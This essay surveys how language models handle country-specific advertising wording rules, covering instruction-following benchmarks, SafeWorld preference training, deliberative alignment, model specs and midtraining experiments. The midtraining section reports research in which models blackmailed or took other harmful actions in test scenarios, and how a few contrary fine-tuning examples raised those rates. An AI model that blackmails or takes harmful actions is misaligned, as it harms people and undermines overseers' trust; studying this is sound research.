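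The assumption that failures are unrelated looks reasonable. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints and found only weak correlations between failures. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below a 50 per cent chance of meeting every constraint when given seven, and twelve of the models fell below it at three or fewer. Some of the constraints were odd, such as avoiding a letter or making each sentence longer than the last, and compliance deteriorated about twice as fast for constraints on structure as for those on words. Models should therefore follow a list of banned words more reliably than they followed the constraints in this test.

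Another reason for optimism about bans is that most of them never matter for a given draft. A fund brochure, for example, would not use the word "probiotic". The relevant *k* is the number of rules the draft is likely to break, which may be five even when the list has 200. Eliav's required words, by contrast, all had to go into the same short essay.

Models seem less reliable at including required wording than at avoiding banned wording. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while also solving a harder task. Compliance with bans hardly fell, but compliance with requirements at the end of the answer fell by up to 50 per cent. The American disclaimer for supplements is this kind of requirement. A program can add it after the model has finished, which is safer than relying on the model to include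 it.

Bans on a type of claim are also harder to follow than bans on a word. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided listed keywords in 99.6 per cent of cases but avoided "unsubstantiated superlatives" in only 74.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.9 and 70.5 per cent. Both models are old, and some of the gap may come from the marking, because deciding whether a superlative is unsubstantiated takes judgement. The results still suggest that instructions will work better for restricted terms than for implied claims. A model told never to write "guaranteed" will mostly comply, but if it is told never to imply a guarantee, the checker will still have quite a lot to catch.

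Models also follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a test in which models had to follow one or more constraints over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent with one constraint and by more than 38 per cent with several. In two of the other experiments Kutomanov reviews, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt restored much of the lost compliance, and it adds only a few tokens.

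### One list for thirty countries

A company that sells in 30 countries and has 20 wording rules for each has 600 rules in total. Arize's results suggest that the best models can keep track of 600 items, but only 20 of these rules apply to any one label.

A list that applied every ban everywhere would block far too much lawful wording. It would be the simplest option, because it would be short and wouldn't require guessing the country. But it would, for example, keep the word "probiotic" off a yoghurt sold in Ohio because of the European Commission's reading of EU law. Required wording can't be merged this way, since a sentence about the American FDA doesn't belong on a label in Lyon.

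The alternative is to make each rule conditional, as in "if the product is for Great Britain, use 'probiotic' only beside the lactose claim". *AGENTIF* (2025) collected prompts that companies write for agents, and conditional rules are common in them. The prompts averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and Kutomanov reports that even the best model tested followed fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts completely. These were 2025 models, so the rate has probably risen.

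Rules for different countries also contradict each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension between instructions helps explain why performance falls as developers add more of them. A prompt that permits a word in one country, restricts it in another and forbids it in a third seems likely to cause the same problem, though the instructions in their study weren't legal rules.

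A better design uses ordinary software to select the country's 20 rules and put only those in the prompt. This is the simplest form of retrieval, and it works only if someone has specified where the product will be sold. Even with only 20 rules in the prompt, a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5's essays broke at least one.

In Vasileva's tests, having a model correct its own answer or taking the best of five attempts let it handle only one or two more constraints. Planning before writing made no difference. Formatting the rules as bullet points instead of plain text had no reliable benefit in Eliav's tests. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5, so a company has to test the placement on the model it uses.

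### SafeWorld and training on examples

Training can teach a model to watch for local rules without a list in the prompt. In *SAFEWORLD*, an early attempt covering many countries, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a test of 2,342 questions about the laws and customs of 50 countries, then trained a small model to answer such questions better.

Yin and colleagues started by having GPT-4-turbo write 100 rules for each of the 50 most populous countries, and then rules for regions and ethnic groups within them. Other model calls checked the rules against the web, and crowdworkers from around the world checked them again. The resulting database had 7,447 customs and 6,652 laws or public policies. No lawyer appears in this process, and this shows in their example of regional variation. They say Indian national law prohibits cow slaughter while some states allow it, but India leaves the matter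 to its states.

From these rules they generated four types of question, each calling for a different kind of answer:

- The user describes something that breaks a rule in a named place. The model should point out the rule.
- The user describes something that would break rules in some places but names no place. The model should cover the main ones.
- The user asks the model to rank two countries' rules or impose one country's rules on another. The model should decline.
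- The user describes something lawful and acceptable. The model should simply help.

The second type resembles a request for a product label with no country, and the last is a test of over-blocking.

For training, Yin and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same question. For a good answer *g* and a bad answer *b*, training minimises

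*loss = −log σ( β log[π(g)/π₀(g)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] )*

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one.

The bad answers came in two kinds. In 26,382 pairs, the bad answer used the right rule but responded in the wrong way, for example by helping cheerfully without mentioning a violation. In the other 19,364, the kind of response was right but the rule was wrong. For example, a man in China might take a green hat as a sign that his partner is unfaithful, and a bad answer of this second kind would warn instead that green hats offend the elderly. For a Spanish yoghurt, a bad answer of the first kind would be lid text with an unauthorised claim and no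 warning, and one of the second kind would be a warning that cites an invented regulation.

The table shows four measures, each from 0 to 1. Coverage is the share of expected rules that the answer mentioned. Faithfulness is the share of mentioned rules that were expected. Factuality is the share of mentioned rules that a model with web access could verify. The last column is the share of answers that were of the right type.

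| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness | Factuality | Right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before training | 0.167 | 0.088 | 0.521 | 0.278 |
| SafeWorldLM (Zephyr after training) | 0.521 | 0.149 | 0.628 | 0.473 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.380 | 0.162 | 0.617 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4-turbo, told to consider regional differences | 0.420 | 0.163 | 0.648 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4-turbo, given retrieved rules | 0.407 | 0.168 | 0.653 | 0.288 |
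| GPT-4-turbo, given the right rule | 0.507 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.332 |

Training tripled the small model's coverage and made it much better at choosing the right kind of answer. Yin and colleagues write that the trained model beat GPT-4-turbo on every measure, but their table shows it slightly behind on faithfulness. Putting the right rule in the prompt worked far better on that measure than anything else, more than doubling GPT-4-turbo's score. Telling GPT-4-turbo to consider regional differences left its faithfulness score almost unchanged.

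Training on the two kinds of bad answer had different effects. A model trained only on pairs whose bad answer had the wrong rule scored highest on factuality, at 0.676. A model trained only on pairs whose bad answer was the wrong kind of response chose the right kind most often, in 51.6 per cent of cases. A developer who wants a model to give warnings at the right moment and cite the right law seems to need both kinds of pair.

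Training mostly taught the model when to mention a rule. Yin and colleagues had excluded the test's rules from the training questions, so the model could not have memorised them there, and the gain in coverage must have come largely from rules it had already learned. This fits the low faithfulness score, though that measure is harsh because correct rules missing from the answer key lower the score.

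About half of the questions concern laws, but the main scores pool these with questions about customs, so 0.521 isn't a measure of legal knowledge. Customs may well be easier for a model to learn, because people write about them in ordinary language and customs seldom change on a particular date. The laws are also ones like drinking ages, which have far fewer conditions than advertising rules.

Later training projects have often been narrower and more detailed. FinGuard, the guard model trained on documents from Chinese regulators, covers one country and one industry. OpenAI took a different approach for general assistants in the same month as SafeWorld.

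### Deliberative alignment

Example-based training leaves the model to work out the rule from the answers it sees. In December 2024 OpenAI published deliberative alignment, which trains a model on the text of the rules as well. It works like this:

1. OpenAI writes a policy for each category of sensitive request. One of the original categories was regulated advice, such as legal and medical advice.
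2. A model that reasons before answering receives a request together with the relevant policy. It works through the policy in writing and then answers.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without having it in front of it.
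5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policy rewards good answers. The judge doesn't see the reasoning, so the model has less incentive to write reasoning that merely looks good.

People have to write the policies but not the example answers. The method ought to suit rules with exceptions. A model that has learned the policy on British titles could reason that "art therapist" is protected, that the biography is for a clinic in Leeds, and that the person's registration status is missing. It could then generate a question about registration. A model trained only on examples might just avoid the title.

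But the model still has to recall the policy, so the problems with recall remain. OpenAI's policies covered broad categories of harm, so its results don't show that a model could memorise the EU's list of health claims with their conditions, let alone 50 countries' lists. The method seems better suited to a page of principles than to a register. A developer can keep the reasoning but supply the policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model from October 2025, works this way with any policy the developer provides.

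### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* publicly describes how its models should behave. The latest version, from 29 October 2026, is organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model subject to both.

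The highest level of instruction, called root, comes only from the Spec, and developers can't override it. The new version puts more emphasis on using this level to prevent "violating applicable laws", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary that compares the old and new versions. For advertising copy, the difficulty is determining which laws are applicable. A developer who tells the model to put "supports immunity" on every label has given an instruction that is lawful for Ohio and unlawful for Lyon. To apply the principle, the model needs both the label's destination and the rule there.

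In an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed to being open about significant changes to a model's behaviour "due to local laws". CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, reproduces the passage, which belongs to the Spec's red-line principles. Mowshowitz reports that these principles are unchanged.

OpenAI's usage policies are more specific about licensed advice than its Spec. The October 2025 version bars customers from using its models for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This puts the duty on the company deploying the model. Which advice requires a licence depends on local law, which differs between countries.

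Anthropic divides the work similarly. Its September 2025 usage policy treats legal, medical, insurance and financial advice to consumers as high-risk. A qualified professional must review the advice before it reaches the consumer, and the operator must disclose that it used AI. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, operators who accept the usage policy take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. But whatever an operator's instructions, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help the operator act illegally against users, for example by breaking consumer protection law.

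Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an account of character and virtue. For restricted terms, this difference may matter less than it sounds, because a model can't work out which job titles Britain protects from good character or from a principle about applicable laws.

Publishing a specification doesn't guarantee that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

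### When the law changes

If Britain protected the title "nutritionist" tomorrow, a clinic could add the new rule to its system prompt the same day. A developer who had trained the old rule into a model would need new examples, another round of training and tests for side effects. Customers using an older version would keep the old rule until they switched. Nearly all the pretraining text would still reflect the old rule.

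Fine-tuning is a poor way to add individual facts. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on a mix of questions it could already answer and questions that required new facts. The model learned the new facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers to other questions it could previously answer. PaLM 2 is now several generations old, but the result is a good reason not to add each legal amendment with a small training run.

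Model editing is more targeted. It changes selected internal weights so that the model gives a new answer to one question. In 2023 Cohen and colleagues made thousands of such edits and checked related questions, much as one might change a country's leader and then ask who the leader's spouse is. The methods often failed to update the related answers, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them. For a newly protected title, the related questions would cover the clinic's job advertisements, its booking page and the abbreviation after a person's name. An edit that corrects only the answer to "is 'nutritionist' protected?" would therefore leave most of the unlawful wording in place.

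Keeping rules outside the model makes them easier to change, but the change can still go wrong. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems build customer-support agents from a company's documents and then update the agents as policies changed over six stages. One of the simulated companies was an airline with more than 10,000 documents, of which only a small fraction stated the rules in force. The others included outdated drafts and superseded versions, and some new rules took effect only on a later date.

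In 15,571 conversations, most failures occurred even though the agent had the right rule. Some agents failed to ask the customer for a decisive detail, and others had all the information they needed but still took the wrong action. Agents that used a compiled summary of the current rules handled changes far better than those that searched the original documents, at about half the running cost. The rules covered refunds and baggage rather than wording, but a compliance team has the same choice between maintaining a single list of current rules and having the model search the original circulars.

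Someone editing such a list should move the old rule to a separate archive instead of adding a correction underneath. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates to a set of values and had to give the latest value for each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of earlier values grew, even when the text stayed the same length. A prompt that kept every stage of FINRA's projections exception, from the 2017 proposal to the 2026 approval, would give the model several outdated entries to pick by mistake.

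This favours training for habits that stay correct when the law changes, such as asking where a product will be sold, relying on a rule given with its date in the prompt over memory, and never claiming to hold a human licence. SafeWorld's results support this, since training most improved the kind of answer given, and the supplied text most improved the accuracy of the rule. The titles, claims and thresholds are better kept in a file that somebody can edit as soon as the law changes.

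## Whether learned rules carry over to rules never shown

A developer can't demonstrate every country's wording rules during training, so it matters how a model handles a held-out rule, one that the training examples left out. Suppose a developer trains a model on British job titles and EU food claims, and a clinic in Montreal then asks it for a nutritionist's biography. A habit might carry over, so the model checks the word "nutritionist" before using it. A concept might carry over, so it recognises that a job title can imply a licence. Or the content of the rule might carry over, so it treats the title as reserved in Quebec.

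A model that has learned only the habit of checking will look up the title "nutritionist" or ask about it. A model that has learned the concept of a protected title, but not the content of the local rules, may guess that the title is protected. That guess is right in Montreal but causes over-blocking in London, where anyone may use the title. Researchers have studied carry-over with invented rules, AI safety and privacy law, but apparently not with restricted terms, so the evidence on whether habit, concept or content carries over is indirect.

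### The argument from arbitrariness

One argument that the content of learned rules can't carry over to rules never shown is that countries protect different titles. Britain protects "dietitian" but not "psychologist" on its own, while Australia's national law does roughly the reverse. A general principle that ignores the country gives the same answer for a title in both places, so it must be wrong in one of them. For example, a model that applied the plausible principle "the law reserves titles where an unqualified person could harm clients" would wrongly treat "psychologist" as protected in Britain. The difference depends on what each country's legislators decided, and a model can learn that only from a source that records it.

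The argument can also be put in terms of probability. For a yes-or-no rule, let *p* be the probability that a country restricts the wording, given everything the model knows about other rules. Then

*best possible accuracy = max(p, 1 − p)*

If 12 of 20 countries protect a title, and nothing the model knows helps it tell which ones do, its best strategy is to answer "protected" every time. It will be right for 60 per cent of the countries, and better reasoning can't raise that figure.

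Rules on wording are only partly arbitrary, so training often helps a model predict rules it was never shown. Most countries restrict who may claim to be a doctor, so a model could predict that rule for a country absent from its training data. It could also predict that a yoghurt label may not claim the product cures cancer. Details are harder to predict, such as whether a title is protected with or without an "s".

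Harmonised law is a harder test for the argument. The EU's list of authorised health claims binds every member state, so a model that has learned the vitamin C entry from French labels has also learned the rule for Poland. Here *p* is close to 0 or 1, and one country's rule does predict another's. The developer needs to supply the entry only once for the whole EU.

However, the model must also know which rules the EU has harmonised. The immunity claim on the yoghurt lid depends on the EU-wide list, but member states disagree about "probiotic". A model that applied one state's practice to the others would often be wrong about "probiotic", even though it would be right about the immunity claim.

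Harmonisation can also end, as it did when Britain set up its own register of health claims. Laws can have the same structure but different content, as with the Medicaid limits of different American states.

The content of a rule learned for one country can carry over to another to the extent that the two share the same law, but someone still has to tell the model where their laws differ.

### One principle or a long list

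In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles, and its judgments replace human feedback in training. Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) asked in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* whether a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, could replace a long list. Their largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over specific harms.

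According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model fills in the meaning of a vague principle from its training data, which may bias the model towards the perspectives most common there. The equivalent principle for advertising would be "follow local law", which a model might interpret using American rules, as models often do when a question doesn't name a country.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and language models are trained on much more text about avoiding harm than about the conditions for writing "light" on a label.

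### A charter with two clauses left out

Midtraining is a newer way to teach rules that the later training examples don't demonstrate. After pretraining, developers train the model further on ordinary-looking documents about the rules, such as manuals and news articles, before turning it into an assistant. They hope that a few demonstrations will then be enough to get the model to follow all the rules the documents described.

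Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns voyages to crews of sailors. A charter of seven clauses decides which crew gets each voyage. Three clauses determine whether a crew qualifies:

- Its skill is at least equal to the difficulty of the voyage.
- It has completed fewer than three voyages that week.
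- It has any speciality that the voyage requires.

If several crews qualify, the other four clauses rank them. The voyage goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest wait since its last voyage, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry number. The charter never mentions price. Because the world is fictional, a model can't have learned the clauses in pretraining.

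The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. No example depended on the other two, the weekly limit and the number of deferrals. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where one of those two clauses determined the right crew and a different crew was cheapest. Each model in the table was trained on either 190 million tokens of documents about the charter or unrelated text.

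| Model | Followed the two held-out clauses, unrelated text | Followed them, charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Both models followed the five demonstrated clauses in at least 96 per cent of cases, whether or not they had read about the charter. Reading about the other two clauses clearly helped, but even the better model followed them only 53 per cent of the time, so it would be of little use for writing labels under rules it had not practised.

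Some of the gain came from worked cases in the documents. About half of the documents worked through a concrete case, and the rest described the charter in general terms. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases on the two held-out clauses with descriptions of the same total length, the gains shrank. They report that the gain was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, which could mean either the share of the gain that remained or the share that was lost. GLM's gain of 34 points would fall to about 25 points on the first reading and about 9 on the second.

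This result is discouraging for a developer who hopes to train a model on the text of many countries' laws and demonstrate only a few of them. Statutes mostly describe rules without working through cases. Regulators' guidance is likely to be more useful because it often includes examples of lawful and unlawful wording. If the result also holds for advertising, a developer should write worked examples for every rule the model needs to follow.

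Baines and colleagues also found that telling the Gemma model at test time to follow the charter, mentioned only by name, made no significant difference, but putting the full rules in the prompt did. A system prompt that says "comply with the UK advertising code" may therefore be much less effective than one that includes the relevant clause, even if the model was trained on the whole code.

### Learning half of a programming language

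Several of the charter's clauses are related because they are about sharing work fairly, but many wording rules have no such connection. A second experiment by Baines and colleagues is closer to that case. They invented "Python 4", a programming language with deliberately odd features. For example, every line ends in two semicolons, and programmers must write AND and OR in capitals.

The documents described all the features, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them and left out another four. The table shows how often the models used each group when a problem called for it, before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples. About 90 per cent of those examples were Python 4 solutions.

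| Model | Read about Python 4? | Four demonstrated features | Four held-out features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 0.0% → 64.3% | 1.2% → 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | Yes | 16.0% → 82.6% | 47.7% → 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 0.0% → 70.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 38.7% → 87.7% | 59.6% → 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | No | 0.0% → 77.1% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Yes | 75.8% → 91.2% | 74.6% → 49.6% |

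The results for the models not trained on text about Python 4 support the argument from arbitrariness. These models learned most of the demonstrated features, but this did not help them with the others. Nobody could infer from the double semicolons that AND needs capitals, just as nobody could infer from the protection of "dietitian" that "art therapist" is also protected.

The models trained on text about the language could use many of the held-out features at first, but they used them less after fine-tuning, which surprised Baines and colleagues. The models may have learned to write Python 4 without those features because they saw about 920 examples that lacked them. Fine-tuning a model on British and EU copy might similarly make it follow Quebec's rules less often, so it would be worth testing rules that the training left out as well as those it covered.

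Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, worked somewhat better. In a version of Gemma 4 31B that reasoned before answering, use of the held-out features rose during training but levelled off at around 20 per cent, while use of the demonstrated features rose above 70 per cent.

### When 2 per cent of the examples disagree

Training data collected from published product pages will include some unlawful claims and some that were lawful only in another country. Baines and colleagues tested how much a few contrary examples matter.

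Baines and colleagues returned to the sailors and gave the models 8,192 fine-tuning examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. These examples are ambiguous, because a model could be following the charter or saving money. They then replaced 164 of them, or 2 per cent, with examples in which the two choices differed and the answer clearly matched only one. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew when another was cheaper.

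| Model | Documents read | All ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Unrelated | 43% | 10% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 75% | 5% | 91% |

The documents had a large effect when all the examples were ambiguous. But 164 examples that favoured the cheapest crew cut GLM's rate from 90 to 13 per cent, and increasing the documents from 190 million tokens to a billion raised it only to 17 per cent. Examples had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. After GLM was trained on documents about maximising profit, 164 examples favouring the charter cut how often it chose the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent.

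For restricted terms, the last column is more encouraging. Gemma followed the charter more often after training on 164 clear examples and no charter documents than after training on 190 million tokens about the charter and only ambiguous examples. Writing clear examples of a particular wording rule, if a developer can do so, may be much cheaper than midtraining. Most ordinary marketing copy is ambiguous in this sense, because a sentence such as "contains vitamin C" is both lawful and good for sales, so the useful examples are those where the tempting phrase is unlawful.

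The two GLM models trained on the charter also gave similar answers to questions about it, whether or not their training included the 2 per cent. Their answers about the clauses were about equally accurate, and they expressed a preference for following rules over making money about equally often. A developer who only asks a model whether "probiotic" is allowed in Spain could therefore miss that it puts the word on Spanish labels anyway.

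Most of these results come from one training run per condition, in simple settings with only a few model families. Baines and colleagues also say that AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. The results are good evidence that midtraining can fail in these ways, but they don't show how often it fails in commercial models.

### Studies that found more carry-over

Chloe Li and colleagues had reported more hopeful results in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), parts of which Baines and colleagues reproduced. In one experiment, Li's team trained a model on documents that linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, then fine-tuned it on examples that favoured cream cheese. They tested whether the model then favoured affordable or American things more generally.

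Whether a model applies a learned rule to rules it was never shown is similar to whether it generalises a concept. If the training examples show a chatbot declining to call itself a doctor, the model could learn the narrow lesson "avoid the word 'doctor'" or the broad one "never claim a licence". Training on documents that explain the reason might favour the broad lesson, which would also cover "dietitian".

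Baines and colleagues looked for an effect that needs both the documents and the examples. If *T* is the strength of the broader preference, *D* means that the model read the documents, and *E* means that it saw the examples, the test is whether

*T(D and E) − T(E only) − T(D only) + T(neither) > 0*

This measure subtracts the separate effects of the documents and the examples. Across six models and two preferences, the remaining effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and not significant in five. Explaining the reason behind examples can therefore broaden what a model learns from them, but not reliably.

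Li's team also tested whether models would take harmful actions, such as blackmail, when a scenario gave them the opportunity. The table gives the rates of harmful behaviour that Baines and colleagues quote from that study.

| Model | Before this training | Examples only | Documents and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen 2.5 with 2 per cent of the examples replaced by harmful ones, the rate rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the model midtrained on the documents, compared with 65 per cent in the model without them. Midtraining therefore gave some protection against bad examples, unlike in the charter experiment with Gemma 27B. With 20 per cent harmful examples, even the midtrained model was back to about its original rate.

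In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios in which an assistant passed up an opportunity to misbehave. Although the scenarios closely resembled the test, harmful behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Another set of examples, less similar to the test, showed an assistant advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this data reduced harmful behaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The result depended on the quality of the advice. A model had rewritten each answer using the relevant section of Claude's constitution, and without this step the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent.

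Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In other runs, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that a model that learns a concept by giving advice can also apply it to its own conduct. For example, a model trained to explain to clinics why an unregistered person shouldn't use a protected title might also stop claiming titles for itself. Having someone rewrite the example answers while consulting the rule seems sensible for wording rules too.

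But Claude surely knew before this training that blackmail is wrong. The training made the model act on a familiar idea, while the sailors' charter was new. A model asked about Quebec needs a fact that it may never have learned and cannot work out by ethical reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues also used examples that gave reasons, while most of the examples used by Baines and colleagues gave only the name of the chosen crew.

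Later training may explain another conflict between the studies. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs behaving well, and a second model on the same amount of text about AIs behaving badly. The two models gave different answers to multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, but after reasoning training they behaved similarly on most conversational tests. On tests that involved taking actions, neither differed significantly on average from a model without the midtraining.

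OpenAI's later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not safety. Kutasov and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to strengthen what the model had learned from the documents. Developers should therefore retest wording rules after any later training, especially training on unrelated tasks.

The best evidence that habits carry over comes from another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and admitting uncertainty, and the model then did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 other evaluations. When they left health and science out of the trait training, the model still improved on health evaluations that used doctors' marking criteria.

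A model that has learned to express uncertainty about medicine might also express uncertainty about whether a title is protected in Quebec. SafeWorld's results fit this, since that training mostly taught a model when to mention a rule. But Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test requests for advertising copy, where the user hasn't asked a question and the model may not detect any uncertainty. The general rule that a chatbot should never claim a licence may be more likely to carry over, because it hardly depends on local facts.

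### From one privacy law to another

The results of two studies of privacy law seem to conflict on whether training on one law helps with another. In *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) used the GDPR and the American health law HIPAA. They trained three small text classifiers, all related to the 2018 model BERT, to decide whether a passage meets a legal requirement. The models' F1 scores were between 0.78 and 0.86 on the GDPR but only 0.14 to 0.56 on HIPAA.

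Ikhwantri and Marijan interpret the lower F1 on HIPAA as poor generalisation from the GDPR. However, the heading of their results table indicates that the models were trained and tested on the same law. If so, the lower F1 is weak evidence about transfer, and may instead be due to the size of the training set, which had 394 examples for HIPAA and more than 362,000 for the GDPR.

Their next experiment is more informative. They took RoBERTa, which had scored 0.56 on HIPAA, and added GDPR examples to its HIPAA training.

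| GDPR examples added | F1 on HIPAA |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| All | 0.70 |
| Best selected half | 0.87 |

European examples helped with the American law. A suitable selection of them did better than the full set, though other selections did worse. The score of 0.87 is probably too high, because it is the best of many combinations on the test set. The combination that did best on the separate validation data, which used only 5 per cent of the GDPR examples, scored 0.81 on the test set.

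The useful examples often described the same safeguard in different words. For instance, a European clause about closing inactive sessions matched HIPAA's requirement for automatic logoff. The less useful examples shared only stock phrases such as "may include but not be limited to". If this holds for advertising, examples about "reduced fat" in one country might teach a checker to look for a comparison product when checking claims in another. Shared stock phrases about a healthy, varied diet might lead it to confuse two different rules.

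Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, found broader improvements with a larger model. They started with OpenThinker-7B, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained to reason about science and mathematics. They first trained it on 5,080 worked answers that the larger model DeepSeek-R1 had written for privacy and AI law cases. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one.

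On new cases under the same three laws (the GDPR, HIPAA and the EU AI Act), average accuracy rose from 79.7 to 88.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues report a larger gain of 17.6 points, but they measured it against the original Qwen, before its science training. Neither figure measures transfer to a new law, because the model was trained on all three.

The evidence of transfer comes from other benchmarks. On LegalBench, which has 162 legal reasoning tasks, the model's score rose from 63.5 to 72.5 per cent. In Chinese law, its score rose by 6.6 points for predicting the criminal charge and by 9.2 points for predicting the prison term.

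European and American privacy cases can't have taught the model the sentence for theft in China. Qwen's pretraining data presumably included a great deal of Chinese law, and the new training may have helped the model apply it. Some of the gain may also have been recovery from the earlier science training, which had cut accuracy on questions about the facts of the legal cases from 72.2 to 60.7 per cent. The legal training raised it to 75.3. Hu and colleagues don't report the original Qwen's scores on LegalBench or the Chinese tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on those tasks went beyond recovery.

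The two studies are compatible if legal skills carry over more easily than legal content. Identifying who did what, comparing it with a condition and reaching a verdict are useful skills under any law. Matching a clause to the right HIPAA requirement also depends on knowing what HIPAA requires, and a small model trained on few American examples had little chance to learn that. Likewise, the guard model FinGuard detected many more violations of new policies after further training on questions about those policies.

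Training on British cases might therefore make a model better at applying Australia's rules on restricted terms, but the model would still need to get those rules from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues also left conflicts between laws for later research, so their results provide little evidence about labels that must satisfy two countries' rules at once.

### Practising with rules that change

If the content of learned rules doesn't carry over to new ones, a developer can put the rule in the prompt and train the model to apply whatever rule it finds there. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) tested this with a model that reads a rule and a case and chooses an action. One of the rules invented for the test had an exception that required the model to deny requests that arrived after a deadline. A program worked out the correct action for each training example.

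The test used rules the model had not seen in training. It included pairs of cases that differed in one condition, such as whether the deadline had passed, which changed the correct action. The trained model got both cases right in 98.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 30 per cent before this training. It also handled reworded rules and some kinds of rule that had not appeared in training.

This is a promising result for wording rules, but *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* does not claim that the model was following the supplied text. The pairs changed the facts and kept the rule the same, so the model might instead have learned a procedure for each type of case. Excluding that possibility would require a counterfactual rule test, which changes the rule and keeps the facts the same.

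A developer could build the same kind of change into training. One prompt might contain an invented country's law that reserves "nutritionist" for registered practitioners, and the next might contain a law that lets anyone use the title. The request for a biography would stay the same, so the model would have to read the law to get both right.

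## Designing a test that covers many jurisdictions

Like that kind of training, a test can keep the request the same and change the law that governs it. Suppose a model writes the same biography for a clinic in Leeds and a clinic in Melbourne, but only one of them may lawfully publish it. A test that covered only Britain or only Australia would not show that the model ignored the country.

### What goes into an item

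An item needs a value for everything the verdict depends on, along with the source clause, the correct result and a lawful alternative wording. One item might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Expression | "Clinical psychologist" |
| Speaker | Ana Ruiz, who has a psychology degree but is not on the HCPC register |
| Product | Private counselling |
| Audience | The public, through a clinic's website |
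| Place | Leeds |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |
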